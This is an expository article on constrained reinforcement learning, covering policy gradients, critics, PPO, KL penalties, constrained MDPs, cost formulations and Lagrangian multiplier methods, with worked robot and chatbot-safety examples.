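# Constrained reinforcement learning: maximising reward under safety constraints, and training critics from rewards that arrive only at the end

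## What a policy, a value function and a critic are

Constrained reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to earn as much reward as it can while keeping one or more measured costs within set limits. For a delivery robot, the reward might be speed and the cost might be the number of collisions. For a chatbot, the reward might be the helpfulness of its answers and the cost might be the rate of harmful ones. These methods build on ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. They use nearly all the same components, so this section explains those first.

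### A robot crossing a room

Suppose a robot has to reach a door two tiles ahead. A glass cabinet stands beside the tile in between, and the robot sometimes knocks it. The robot can go straight, which takes two moves, or step aside, pass the cabinet at a distance and step back, which takes four. Each move has a reward of −1, and the move that reaches the door earns a further 12.

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here, the tile the robot stands on), a set of actions (a step in one of four directions), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. It is now usually a neural network with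 adjustable weights $\theta$.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some step $t$ onwards. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can shrink the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the straight route has a return of 10 and the detour 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 8.9 and about 5.3. The detour's return falls further because its twelve points come later. A discount closer to 1 reduces later rewards less. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a final reward of 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$, which is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. A discount below 1 also keeps the return finite in tasks that never end.

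The value function is the expected return from a state, given that the policy chooses every action from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

If the policy picks the two routes with equal probability and then stays on the chosen route, the starting tile has a value of 9 (with $\gamma = 1$, as in everything below). The value depends on the policy as well as the tile, so under a policy that always goes straight, the same tile has a value of 10.

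### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

The same definitions apply to a language model, which writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) defines the state as $s_t = (x, y_{1:t})$, the prompt $x$ together with the first $t$ tokens of the answer, and the action as the next token. The policy is the language model. The state and action fully determine the next state, which is the old text with the new token added to the end.

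The number of actions and the timing of the reward do change. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early work of this kind, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the model has 50,257 possible actions at each step, compared with the robot's four. In most such training, the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human comparisons of answers. It scores only the finished answer, which makes this a terminal reward, meaning one that is zero at every step until the last.

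Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that practitioners usually leave out the discount for language models. The return from every token of an answer is then the final score. Many implementations go further and treat the whole answer as a single action. This doesn't affect the expected score, but it gives no way to represent the values of unfinished answers, which can differ. Suppose a model asked how to clean a floor has written "Mix the bleach with". Three times in four it continues with "water", and those answers score 0.8 on average. Otherwise it continues with "ammonia", which makes a toxic gas, and the answer scores 0. The value of the unfinished answer is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

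### The policy gradient

Training needs to know in which direction to change $\theta$ so that the expected return rises. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory (one complete run of states and actions), $R(\tau)$ for its total reward and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability under the policy. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

Here $\theta$ affects only how likely each trajectory is. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, one can write $\nabla p$ as $p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient back into an average over runs:

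$$\nabla J = \sum_{\tau} \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

Now $p_\theta(\tau)$ is a product: the probability of the first state, then, for each step, the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. The logarithm makes the product a sum, and only the policy's terms contain $\theta$. The rest vanish on differentiation, which is why the method works without any model of the floor:

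$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\sum_t R(\tau)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

An action cannot change rewards that came before it, so the terms that pair the action with those rewards average to zero, and $G_t$ can replace $R(\tau)$. The REINFORCE algorithm, which dates from 1992, samples some runs, raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed, and repeats.

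### Baselines and advantages

The estimate is right on average but very noisy. Suppose the robot's probability of going straight is a logistic function of a single weight $\theta$, and is currently one half. Then $\nabla \log \pi$ is $+\tfrac12$ for the straight route and $-\tfrac12$ for the detour. A straight run contributes $\tfrac12 \times 10 = 5$ to the gradient and a detour contributes $-\tfrac12 \times 8 = -4$. The average, 0.5, correctly favours going straight, but the individual samples are eight to ten times as large and differ in sign.

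Subtract 9 from every return first. A straight run now contributes $\tfrac12 \times 1$ and a detour $-\tfrac12 \times (-1)$, which is 0.5 both times. The average has not moved, and in this tiny case the noise is gone altogether. Real problems are less obliging, but the average stays put in all of them. For any baseline $b(s)$ that does not depend on the action,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

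The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) points out that computing exactly which baseline removes the most noise would require the reward of every possible output. It instead minimises an upper bound on the noise, and the baseline that does this is the value function, which is the expected reward given the input. The choice of baseline matters most when rewards are sparse. Lambert observes that returns of 0 or 1 vary more than returns that cluster.

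With the value function as baseline, what multiplies each gradient term is an estimate of the advantage,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Going straight has an advantage of +1 and the detour −1. In the cleaning answer "water" has +0.2 and "ammonia" −0.6; weighted by their probabilities, the two cancel, as advantages always do.

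### Actor and critic

An actor-critic method learns the value function alongside the policy. The policy is the actor, and the critic is a network $V_w(s)$, with weights $w$, that predicts the return.

Fitting the critic is ordinary regression. The program runs the policy, pairs each visited state with the return that followed, and adjusts $w$ to reduce the squared error $(V_w(s_t) - G_t)^2$. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the mean return, so the prediction for the starting tile settles near 9, although no single run returns 9. The actor's update then uses the difference $G_t - V_w(s_t)$ as its advantage estimate.

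A critic can also estimate the reward from the part of the run that has not happened yet. The quantity $r_t + \gamma V_w(s_{t+1}) - V_w(s_t)$ uses this to estimate the advantage of one step before the run ends. It is less noisy than the full return, but it inherits any errors in the critic. Generalised advantage estimation, a later refinement, blends the one-step estimate with the full return. Because values change whenever the policy does, Murphy advises letting the critic learn faster than the actor.

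According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of control methods, adding a critic usually makes training more stable and efficient than using a pure policy gradient. With language models, a critic also takes a lot of extra computing resources, because it is typically another copy of the language model that outputs one predicted value per token. Lambert describes a full set-up that holds four networks at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model.

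### PPO's clipped update

Sampling runs is slow, so it pays to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the one that produced the data. The correction is to weight each advantage by the ratio

$$\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

which starts at 1 and drifts as training proceeds. Left alone it can drift a long way. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to stop this, with the objective

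$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)\right].$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and a common choice is $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.30. If the action's advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.36 and is flat beyond that, so the gradient from that sample is zero. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.24. Because the formula takes a minimum, the gradient still corrects moves in the wrong direction. For example, if the advantage is positive but the probability has fallen to 0.20, the unclipped term applies and the gradient pushes the probability back up. The probability can still pass 0.36, because other samples change the same weights.

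Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. Without clipping or a penalty on the size of the update, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ gave 0.82, while clipping at 0.1 or 0.3 gave 0.76 and 0.70. The best variant with a penalty gave 0.74. The results support limiting the update in some way much more strongly than they support clipping in particular, since changing $\varepsilon$ moves the score about as much as switching from clipping to a penalty.

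### Staying near the reference policy

Clipping compares each policy with the one just before it. Thousands of small updates can still take a language model far from where it began, into text unlike anything the reward model learned from, where its scores mean little. The usual remedy is a charge for distance from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the charge from the score and trained on what remained,

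$$R_\beta(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the difference in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another; hence the name KL penalty. The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, so PPO implementations usually charge each token for its own share and add the score at the last one.

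The policy that maximises this reward on average has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right).$$

Suppose the reference model gives a dull answer, scored 0, with probability 0.9 and a good answer, scored 1, with probability 0.1. The good answer's probability rises to 0.23 when $\beta = 1$ and to 0.94 when $\beta = 0.2$. With no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, a collapse that the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats as the main thing the penalty prevents. The penalty also limits reward. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model to continue stories in a cheerful tone, letting it move further from the reference brought higher reward but less natural text. Lambert reports that many training runs for reasoning, where a program can check the answer,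 now switch the penalty off.

$\beta$ is hard to choose. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, so in some experiments they set a target distance and adjusted $\beta$ during training to meet it. Schulman and colleagues had already found the same problem in robot control, where no single penalty weight worked for every task, or even throughout one training run.

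A safety requirement makes that trouble worse, because a single reward cannot express a limit. If the robot loses ten points for each knock against the cabinet, a straight route that knocks it on one crossing in ten still averages 9 points against the detour's 8, whatever rate of knocks the owner meant to allow. The other difficulty is that a single final score gives little information about which step mattered. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) points out that, apart from the KL penalty, the model gets no useful feedback on the tokens before the end. "Ammonia" and the harmless words around it therefore all receive the same zero.

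## Writing a safety requirement as a constraint

The robot's owner may accept one knock against the cabinet in every fifty crossings. Expressing that limit requires a cost at each step, separate from the reward. Here the cost is 1 for a knock and 0 otherwise. The limit applies only to the cost, so nobody has to decide how many points to deduct from the reward for a knock.

### The constrained Markov decision process

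A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more costs $c_1,\dots,c_m$ and a budget $d_i$ for each. Every policy has a reward return and, for each cost, a cost return:

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_{c_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A policy is feasible if $J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i$ for every $i$, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest $J_r$. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) assumes that at least one feasible policy exists. In practice somebody has to check this, because the problem has no solution if no policy can meet the budgets $d_i$. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) proposes using the same definition for text, with costs that come from harmful behaviour.

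The standard reference is Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, who reduced the case with finitely many states to a linear programme, meaning the maximisation of a weighted sum under linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state, which together form its occupancy measure:

$$\nu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

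The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. The reward return is then $\sum \nu(s,a)\,r(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, which is linear in $\nu$, and so is every cost return. With $p_0$ for the distribution of starting states and $P$ for the transition probabilities, the programme is

$$\max_{\nu\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,d_i,$$

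$$\sum_a \nu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\nu(s',a').$$

The last line is a conservation rule that requires the time spent in a state to match the runs that start there plus the transitions into it. Dividing $\nu(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in state $s$ gives the policy's probability of taking action $a$ there.

This works for a room with a few dozen tiles and a known floor. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion texts of just two tokens, so language models have to learn from samples instead.

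### A budget that calls for a mixture

Suppose the robot makes a single choice. Going fast earns a reward of 10 at cost 1, going slow earns 4 at cost 0, and the budget is 0.2. If the robot goes fast with probability $p$, its expected reward is $4+6p$ and its expected cost is $p$. The best feasible policy therefore has $p=0.2$ and earns 5.2 on average. Always going fast exceeds the budget, so the only feasible deterministic policy is to always go slow, which earns 4.

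An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, so randomising is never necessary. In a blog post on the difference, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) also shows that the best policy for a CMDP can depend on where runs start. Suppose half of the robot's trips now go through an empty corridor where going fast adds no cost. The average cost over all trips falls to $p/2$, so the robot may go fast on 40% of the remaining trips. Similarly, adding harmless prompts to a chatbot's training set loosens the limit on the dangerous ones, although the budget has not changed.

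Some engineers will object to a safety-critical system that chooses actions at random. Szepesvári grants that randomness makes accountability and explanation harder, but notes that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, found optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits the randomisation along any run. Language models usually sample their tokens, so their behaviour is already random.

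### Why a fixed weight can miss the budget

The usual alternative is to subtract a hand-picked penalty of $\mu$ points per unit of cost and train on $r-\mu c$ as an ordinary reward. In the example, a mixture then scores $4+(6-\mu)p$. If $\mu$ is below 6, the robot always goes fast, at five times the permitted cost, and if $\mu$ is above 6, it always goes slow. At exactly 6, every mixture scores 4, including the 20% mixture.

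Six is the correct multiplier, since each extra unit of budget would raise the achievable reward by six points. Szepesvári warns that finding this multiplier and then fixing it does not solve the CMDP. A different reward on the same states and actions would not help either, because the return of a mixture of two policies is an average of their returns and so can't exceed the better one. This raises a difficulty for the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, aims to specify the conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

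The jump at 6 happens because the return is linear in $p$, and adding a KL penalty makes it nonlinear. If the reference policy goes fast half the time, the KL-regularised optimum has odds of exactly $e^{(6-\mu)/\beta}$ for fast against slow. With $\beta=1$, a weight of $\mu=7.39$ produces the 20% mixture. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 without changing the weight makes the robot go fast 0.1% of the time, whereas the budget of 0.2 would have needed no adjustment.

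A fixed weight also works if it applies only to cost above the budget. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a method for language models, uses the penalty $\max(J_c(\pi)-d,\,0)$, which is zero until the average cost exceeds the budget. In the example, any weight above 6 then makes $p=0.2$ the unique best choice. However, this penalty includes the budget explicitly, so it is closer to a constraint than to a weighted sum. Its gradient also jumps from zero at the budget, where a noisy estimate of the cost is most likely to fall on the wrong side.

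Outside such simple cases, the constrained solution may not even tie for the minimum of a weighted sum. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit $d$. The solution is $x=\arcsin d$. Minimising $\cos x+\mu\sin x$ instead gives $\pi/2$ for every weight $\mu$ below 1, which ignores the limit, and 0 for every weight above 1, which makes $\cos x$ far larger than the limit requires. At a weight of 1, the two endpoints tie, and the weighted sum is still higher at the constrained solution than at either of them. Neural networks can have trade-offs of this shape, and checking whether one does requires tracing the trade-off near the limit, which amounts to solving the constrained problem.

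### When to use a constraint and when a penalty

Ramirez and colleagues object that a penalty weight has no direct meaning, so finding a good one takes repeated training runs. In one of their experiments, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. Tuning a penalty to reach that figure took seven full runs, while a constrained method can do it in one. In another, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. With a multiplier that adapts during training, 15 of the 20 step sizes on the same grid brought the average to the target. Accuracy there was 84%, against 74% for the penalty run closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well find a weight that works,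 so the experiment is evidence that results are sensitive to the weight but doesn't show that no good weight exists.

They have a second argument that I find harder to answer with a better search: a budget is a claim that somebody can check.

 Loosening it from 1% to 2% visibly changes the specification, whereas lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning.

Penalties are still better for some problems. If every knock leads to a repair bill of known size, subtracting the bill from the reward gives the right behaviour, and any limit on knocks would be arbitrary. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. They also admit that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model may break a limit on new data even if it met that limit on its training data (as may also happen with a penalty).

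A penalty with a well-chosen weight can also match a constrained method. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without letting its base drop below 0.4 metres. PPO with a suitable safety penalty was about as safe as their constrained method and performed about as well. But the right weight varied a lot between tasks, and they knew of no way to choose it in advance. When they raised the penalties in a drone task, PPO's training became unstable. A penalty is therefore reasonable when training runs take little compute and there is a natural way to weigh the cost against the reward. A constraint states the problem more directly when a regulator or customer has set a numerical limit.

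### Expected costs and hidden tails

A budget can apply to different features of the cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) catalogues seven formulations and proves how they relate. The table gives the main ones, along with conditional value at risk. $C$ is the total cost of a run and $U$ is the set of unsafe states.

| Limit | Formula | Promise |
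|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$ | The average over runs is within budget |
| Chance constraint | $\Pr(\text{some } s_t\in U)\le\delta$ | At most a share $\delta$ of runs ever becomes unsafe |
| Conditional value at risk | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$ | The worst share $\alpha$ of runs averages within budget |
| State-wise, on average | $\mathbb{E}[c(s_t,a_t)]\le d_t$ for all $t$ | The average cost is within its limit at every step |
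| Almost sure, total | $\Pr(C\le d)=1$ | Every run is within budget |
| Almost sure, state-wise | $\Pr(c(s_t,a_t)\le d)=1$ for all $t$ | No step exceeds the limit |

The expected cost is the easiest to train on because it has the same form as the reward return, so value functions, critics and policy gradients can be used for it too. Its weakness is that low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones in the average.

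Suppose a cost model, a network trained on labels to score how harmful an answer is, gives negative scores to harmless answers and positive scores to harmful ones. If 95% of answers score −1 and 5% score +10, the average is $-0.95+0.5=-0.45$. This meets a limit of 0 on the average score, even though one answer in twenty is badly harmful.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". It replaces each answer's cost with $\max(C,0)$ before averaging, so that harmless answers can't offset harmful ones. The average in the example becomes 0.5, and a limit of 0 now requires every answer to be harmless. In the experiments, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training with Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost, compared with only a few under the new rule. *Certifiable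 Safe RLHF* takes the maximum after averaging, which gives 0 in the example and so permits the harmful answers. It argues that limiting every single answer is a worst-case requirement over all possible text and makes training brittle. That concern about optimisation is reasonable, but an average that lets harmless answers offset harmful ones is still not a good measure of harm.

### Indicator costs and violation rates

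An indicator cost is 1 if something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. With one indicator per answer, the expected cost is the share of answers that are harmful, so a budget of 0.01 allows one harmful answer in a hundred. The policy above exceeds this budget because 5% of its answers are harmful. A limit of this kind is easy to understand, but it ignores severity, since a rude remark and instructions for a weapon both get a cost of 1. Rare violations also give a noisy signal. If 1% of answers are harmful, a batch of 100 will contain no harmful answers 37% of the time.

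An indicator at each step counts a robot's unsafe steps, not the share of runs with a violation. The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so a limit on the expected number also enforces a chance constraint at the same level. This limit can be much stricter than the chance constraint requires. If one run in a thousand becomes unsafe and stays unsafe for 100 steps, the expected number of violations is 0.1, but the probability of a violation is 0.001. A limit of 0.01 on the expected number would reject this policy, even though its probability of violation is a tenth of what a 1% chance constraint allows.

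The most direct approach is to use a single indicator of whether the robot stayed safe for the whole episode. Mestres and colleagues found that this tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is sparse. They instead used a cost at each step, with a graded part that rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe region, so that the policy receives a signal before a violation. They also discounted the cost, which worked better in practice but weakens the guarantee. With $\gamma=0.99$, for example, a fall at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a fall at the start.

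### Limits on the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. For the chatbot above, the worst 5% of answers have an average cost of 10, and the worst 10% have an average cost of 4.5. The policy would meet a CVaR limit of 0 only if $\alpha$ were at least 55%.

An expected-cost limit controls this tail only loosely. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) shows that for non-negative costs, a limit of $d$ on the average allows a CVaR of up to about $d/\alpha$. With an average limit of 25, one run in ten could have a cost of 250 if the others had a cost of zero.

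An ordinary critic predicts only the mean cost, which is not enough to train on CVaR. Keswani and colleagues trained a critic to predict the quantiles of the cost, then averaged the highest ones. Their bound on the error in this average grows as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so at $\alpha=0.05$ errors in the quantiles can be magnified about 4.5 times. The critic also has little data on the tail, because only 5% of runs fall in it. On ten simulated control tasks, their method had the lowest cost in seven while keeping competitive rewards. It also changed how the reward critics learn, so these results can't be attributed to the tail limit alone.

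### Limits that hold every time

An almost-sure limit allows no exceptions. In the fast and slow example, it rules out going fast altogether, which lowers the reward from 5.2 to 4. Wachi and colleagues observe that limits of this kind usually give more safety and less reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the two kinds of limit on a small problem with two actions. One action gives one point of reward and one point of damage and can be repeated, while the other ends the episode. Under an almost-sure limit of 5, the best policy takes the damaging action exactly five times and then stops. Under an average limit of 5, the paper's optimal policy takes it with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies average five points of damage, but the second exceeds ten in about 13% of episodes.

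A policy can stop after five only if it tracks how much damage it has already done. Wachi and colleagues show that adding the unspent budget to the state turns a limit on the total cost into a limit on each step, where the next cost must not exceed the remaining budget. This makes the state larger, and the critic has to learn how values change with the remaining budget.

Limits on individual steps suit machines that a single mistake can break. Kushwaha and colleagues give limits on motor torque, the distance between vehicles and a drone's altitude as examples. Designers often enforce such limits with a filter outside the policy that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The filter therefore needs some way to predict what an action will do. Prediction is harder for text. Whether "Mix the bleach with" becomes dangerous depends on the next word, so a limit on each token requires predicting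 how the answer will end.

### Safety during training

Each of these formulas applies to a single policy, but training goes through thousands of policies. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that guarantee safety only after convergence from those that also guarantee it during training. Among the online methods they list for expected cumulative cost, only one guarantees safety at both stages, and many of the best known don't guarantee it at either.

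Work on safe exploration tries to satisfy the constraints throughout learning. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), motivated by planetary exploration and healthcare, treats problems in which the constraints must hold almost surely even during learning. The agent cannot find out that an action is dangerous by trying it, so it needs prior knowledge, such as a starting policy that is already safe.

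Mestres and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability the violation at every later update stays below a bound, which depends on the bias of the estimates and shrinks as the number of runs per update grows. That probability falls with each update. For example, a failure chance of 1 in 10,000 per update leaves 90% confidence after 1,000 updates. Their experiments did not meet the guarantee's conditions on run numbers and step sizes, though the policies were safer in practice than the theory guarantees. The team also trained the policies in simulation, where falls do no damage, before moving them to a real humanoid and a real drone. Learning from a fixed set of recorded data also avoids unsafe actions during training, because the agent takes no actions until training ends.

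During training, a language model's harmful answers normally go only to the cost model, so it is often enough to constrain the final policy. This is no longer true if the model has live tools during training.

### Learning the constraint from data

Many requirements are easier to recognise than to write down. One approach infers them from behaviour known to be acceptable. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Lindner and co-workers that starts from demonstrations by several safe policies. If one acceptable policy averages 0.1 knocks per crossing and another 0.3, choosing between them with equal probability averages 0.2, which must also be within the budget, whatever the budget is. The same reasoning works for any cost that is a weighted sum of measured features. Every mixture of the demonstrated policies must therefore be safe, although there may be other safe policies.

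Chen and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. They took the model's internal activations at the end of texts labelled safe or unsafe, and fitted a polytope, a region with flat boundaries, that encloses the safe examples. If the activations leave this region during generation, an algorithm moves them to a nearby point inside it. The method is a filter rather than constrained training because it does not change the policy's weights.

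They fitted the boundaries on examples from the three most effective of nine attack methods, then tested it on three models against all nine. It reduced the attacks' success rate more than most rival defences and left scores on a general-knowledge test intact. An ordinary neural-network classifier of the same size was more accurate on test examples (97% against 91% for Llama2-7B), but the separate boundaries are easier to interpret because they tend to specialise in different kinds of harm. The thresholds are learned too, so there is no longer a stated budget to check the model against, and readers have to go back to the labels to find out how much harm the constraint permits.

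## Enforcing the constraint with an adaptive penalty

In the fast and slow example, the right penalty was six points per unit of cost, but we had to solve the problem to compute it. Lagrangian methods find the penalty during training. They raise the multiplier $\mu$ while the measured cost exceeds the budget and lower it while the cost is below the budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. The update rule is simple, but the policy takes time to respond when $\mu$ changes, and this delay causes much of the trouble in practice.

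### The Lagrangian and its dual

For one cost with budget $d$, the Lagrangian combines the reward with a charge for any cost above the budget:

$$L(\pi,\mu)=J_r(\pi)-\mu\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \mu\ge 0.$$

Fix a policy and look for the $\mu$ that makes $L$ as low as possible. If the policy exceeds its budget, $L$ falls without limit as $\mu$ grows. If the policy is feasible, the charge is zero or negative, so $L$ is lowest at $\mu=0$, where it equals the reward. Choosing the policy with the highest of these minima therefore solves the constrained problem:

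$$P^\star=\max_\pi\,\min_{\mu\ge 0}\,L(\pi,\mu).$$

Swapping the maximum and the minimum gives an easier problem. For a fixed $\mu$, the highest value that any policy can reach is the dual function,

$$D(\mu)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\mu).$$

The term $\mu d$ does not depend on the policy, so computing $D(\mu)$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\mu c$. A feasible policy's Lagrangian is at least its reward, so $D(\mu)$ is an upper bound on $P^\star$ for every $\mu$. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that minimises this bound, and the minimum is $D^\star$.

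If the robot goes fast with probability $p$, then $L=4+6p-\mu(p-0.2)$. The best choice switches from $p=1$ to $p=0$ at $\mu=6$, so

$$D(\mu)=\begin{cases}10-0.8\mu & \mu\le 6\\ 4+0.2\mu & \mu\ge 6.\end{cases}$$

The two lines meet at $\mu=6$, where $D=5.2$. The best feasible mixture also earns 5.2. Together, $p=0.2$ and $\mu=6$ form a saddle point, a pair that satisfies

$$L(\pi,\mu^\star)\le L(\pi^\star,\mu^\star)\le L(\pi^\star,\mu)\quad\text{for all }\pi\text{ and all }\mu\ge 0.$$

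### The alternating update

For any one policy, $L$ is a straight line in $\mu$. The dual function is the maximum of these lines, so it is convex, and moving downhill always leads to its minimum. Its slope at $\mu$ is $d-J_c(\pi_\mu)$, where $\pi_\mu$ is the best policy for that multiplier. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ therefore raises $\mu$ when the cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under budget.

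1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the advantages for the reward, $A_r$, and for the cost, $A_c$, and improve the policy on $A_r-\mu A_c$.
3. Measure the average cost $\hat J_c$ of the new policy and set $\mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \mu+\eta(\hat J_c-d)\big)$.
4. Return to step 1 with the new multiplier.

The maximum in step 3 stops $\mu$ from becoming negative, because a negative $\mu$ would reward the policy for causing harm. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier. Many programs save time by reusing the batch from step 1 to measure the cost.

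In theory, step 2 finds the best policy for the current $\mu$. PPO-Lagrangian, a common version, takes a few clipped PPO steps instead. Proofs of convergence then rely on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that with such slow updates, many policies may break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

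### A greedy agent that never settles

Suppose $\mu$ starts at 1, the step size is 2, and the robot always picks the action with the higher penalised reward. A fast round raises $\mu$ by $2\times(1-0.2)=1.6$, and a slow round lowers it by $2\times 0.2=0.4$.

| Round | $\mu$ | Choice | Cost | Next $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | fast | 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | fast | 1 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.2 | fast | 1 | 5.8 |
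| 4 | 5.8 | fast | 1 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 7.4 | slow | 0 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | slow | 0 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 6.6 | slow | 0 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 6.2 | slow | 0 | 5.8 |

Round 9 repeats round 4, so the multiplier cycles through 5.8, 7.4, 7.0, 6.6 and 6.2 for the rest of training. The robot goes fast once in every five rounds. Its average cost is exactly 0.2 and its average reward is 5.2, the same as for the best mixture. However, no policy in the run has a cost of 0.2.

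A smaller step narrows the cycle but doesn't remove it. With $\eta=0.1$, the multiplier stays between 5.98 and 6.08, but the robot still switches between always fast and always slow. Starting from $\mu=1$, the multiplier also takes 63 rounds to reach its cycle, compared with four at $\eta=2$. The robot incurs five times the permitted cost in each of the 63 rounds.

### Zero duality gap

The difference $D^\star-P^\star$ is the duality gap. If it were large, the multiplier update could be solving the wrong problem. This is a concern because $J_r$ and $J_c$ are not convex or concave functions of the policy. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is still zero if the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy is strictly within every budget (Slater's condition).

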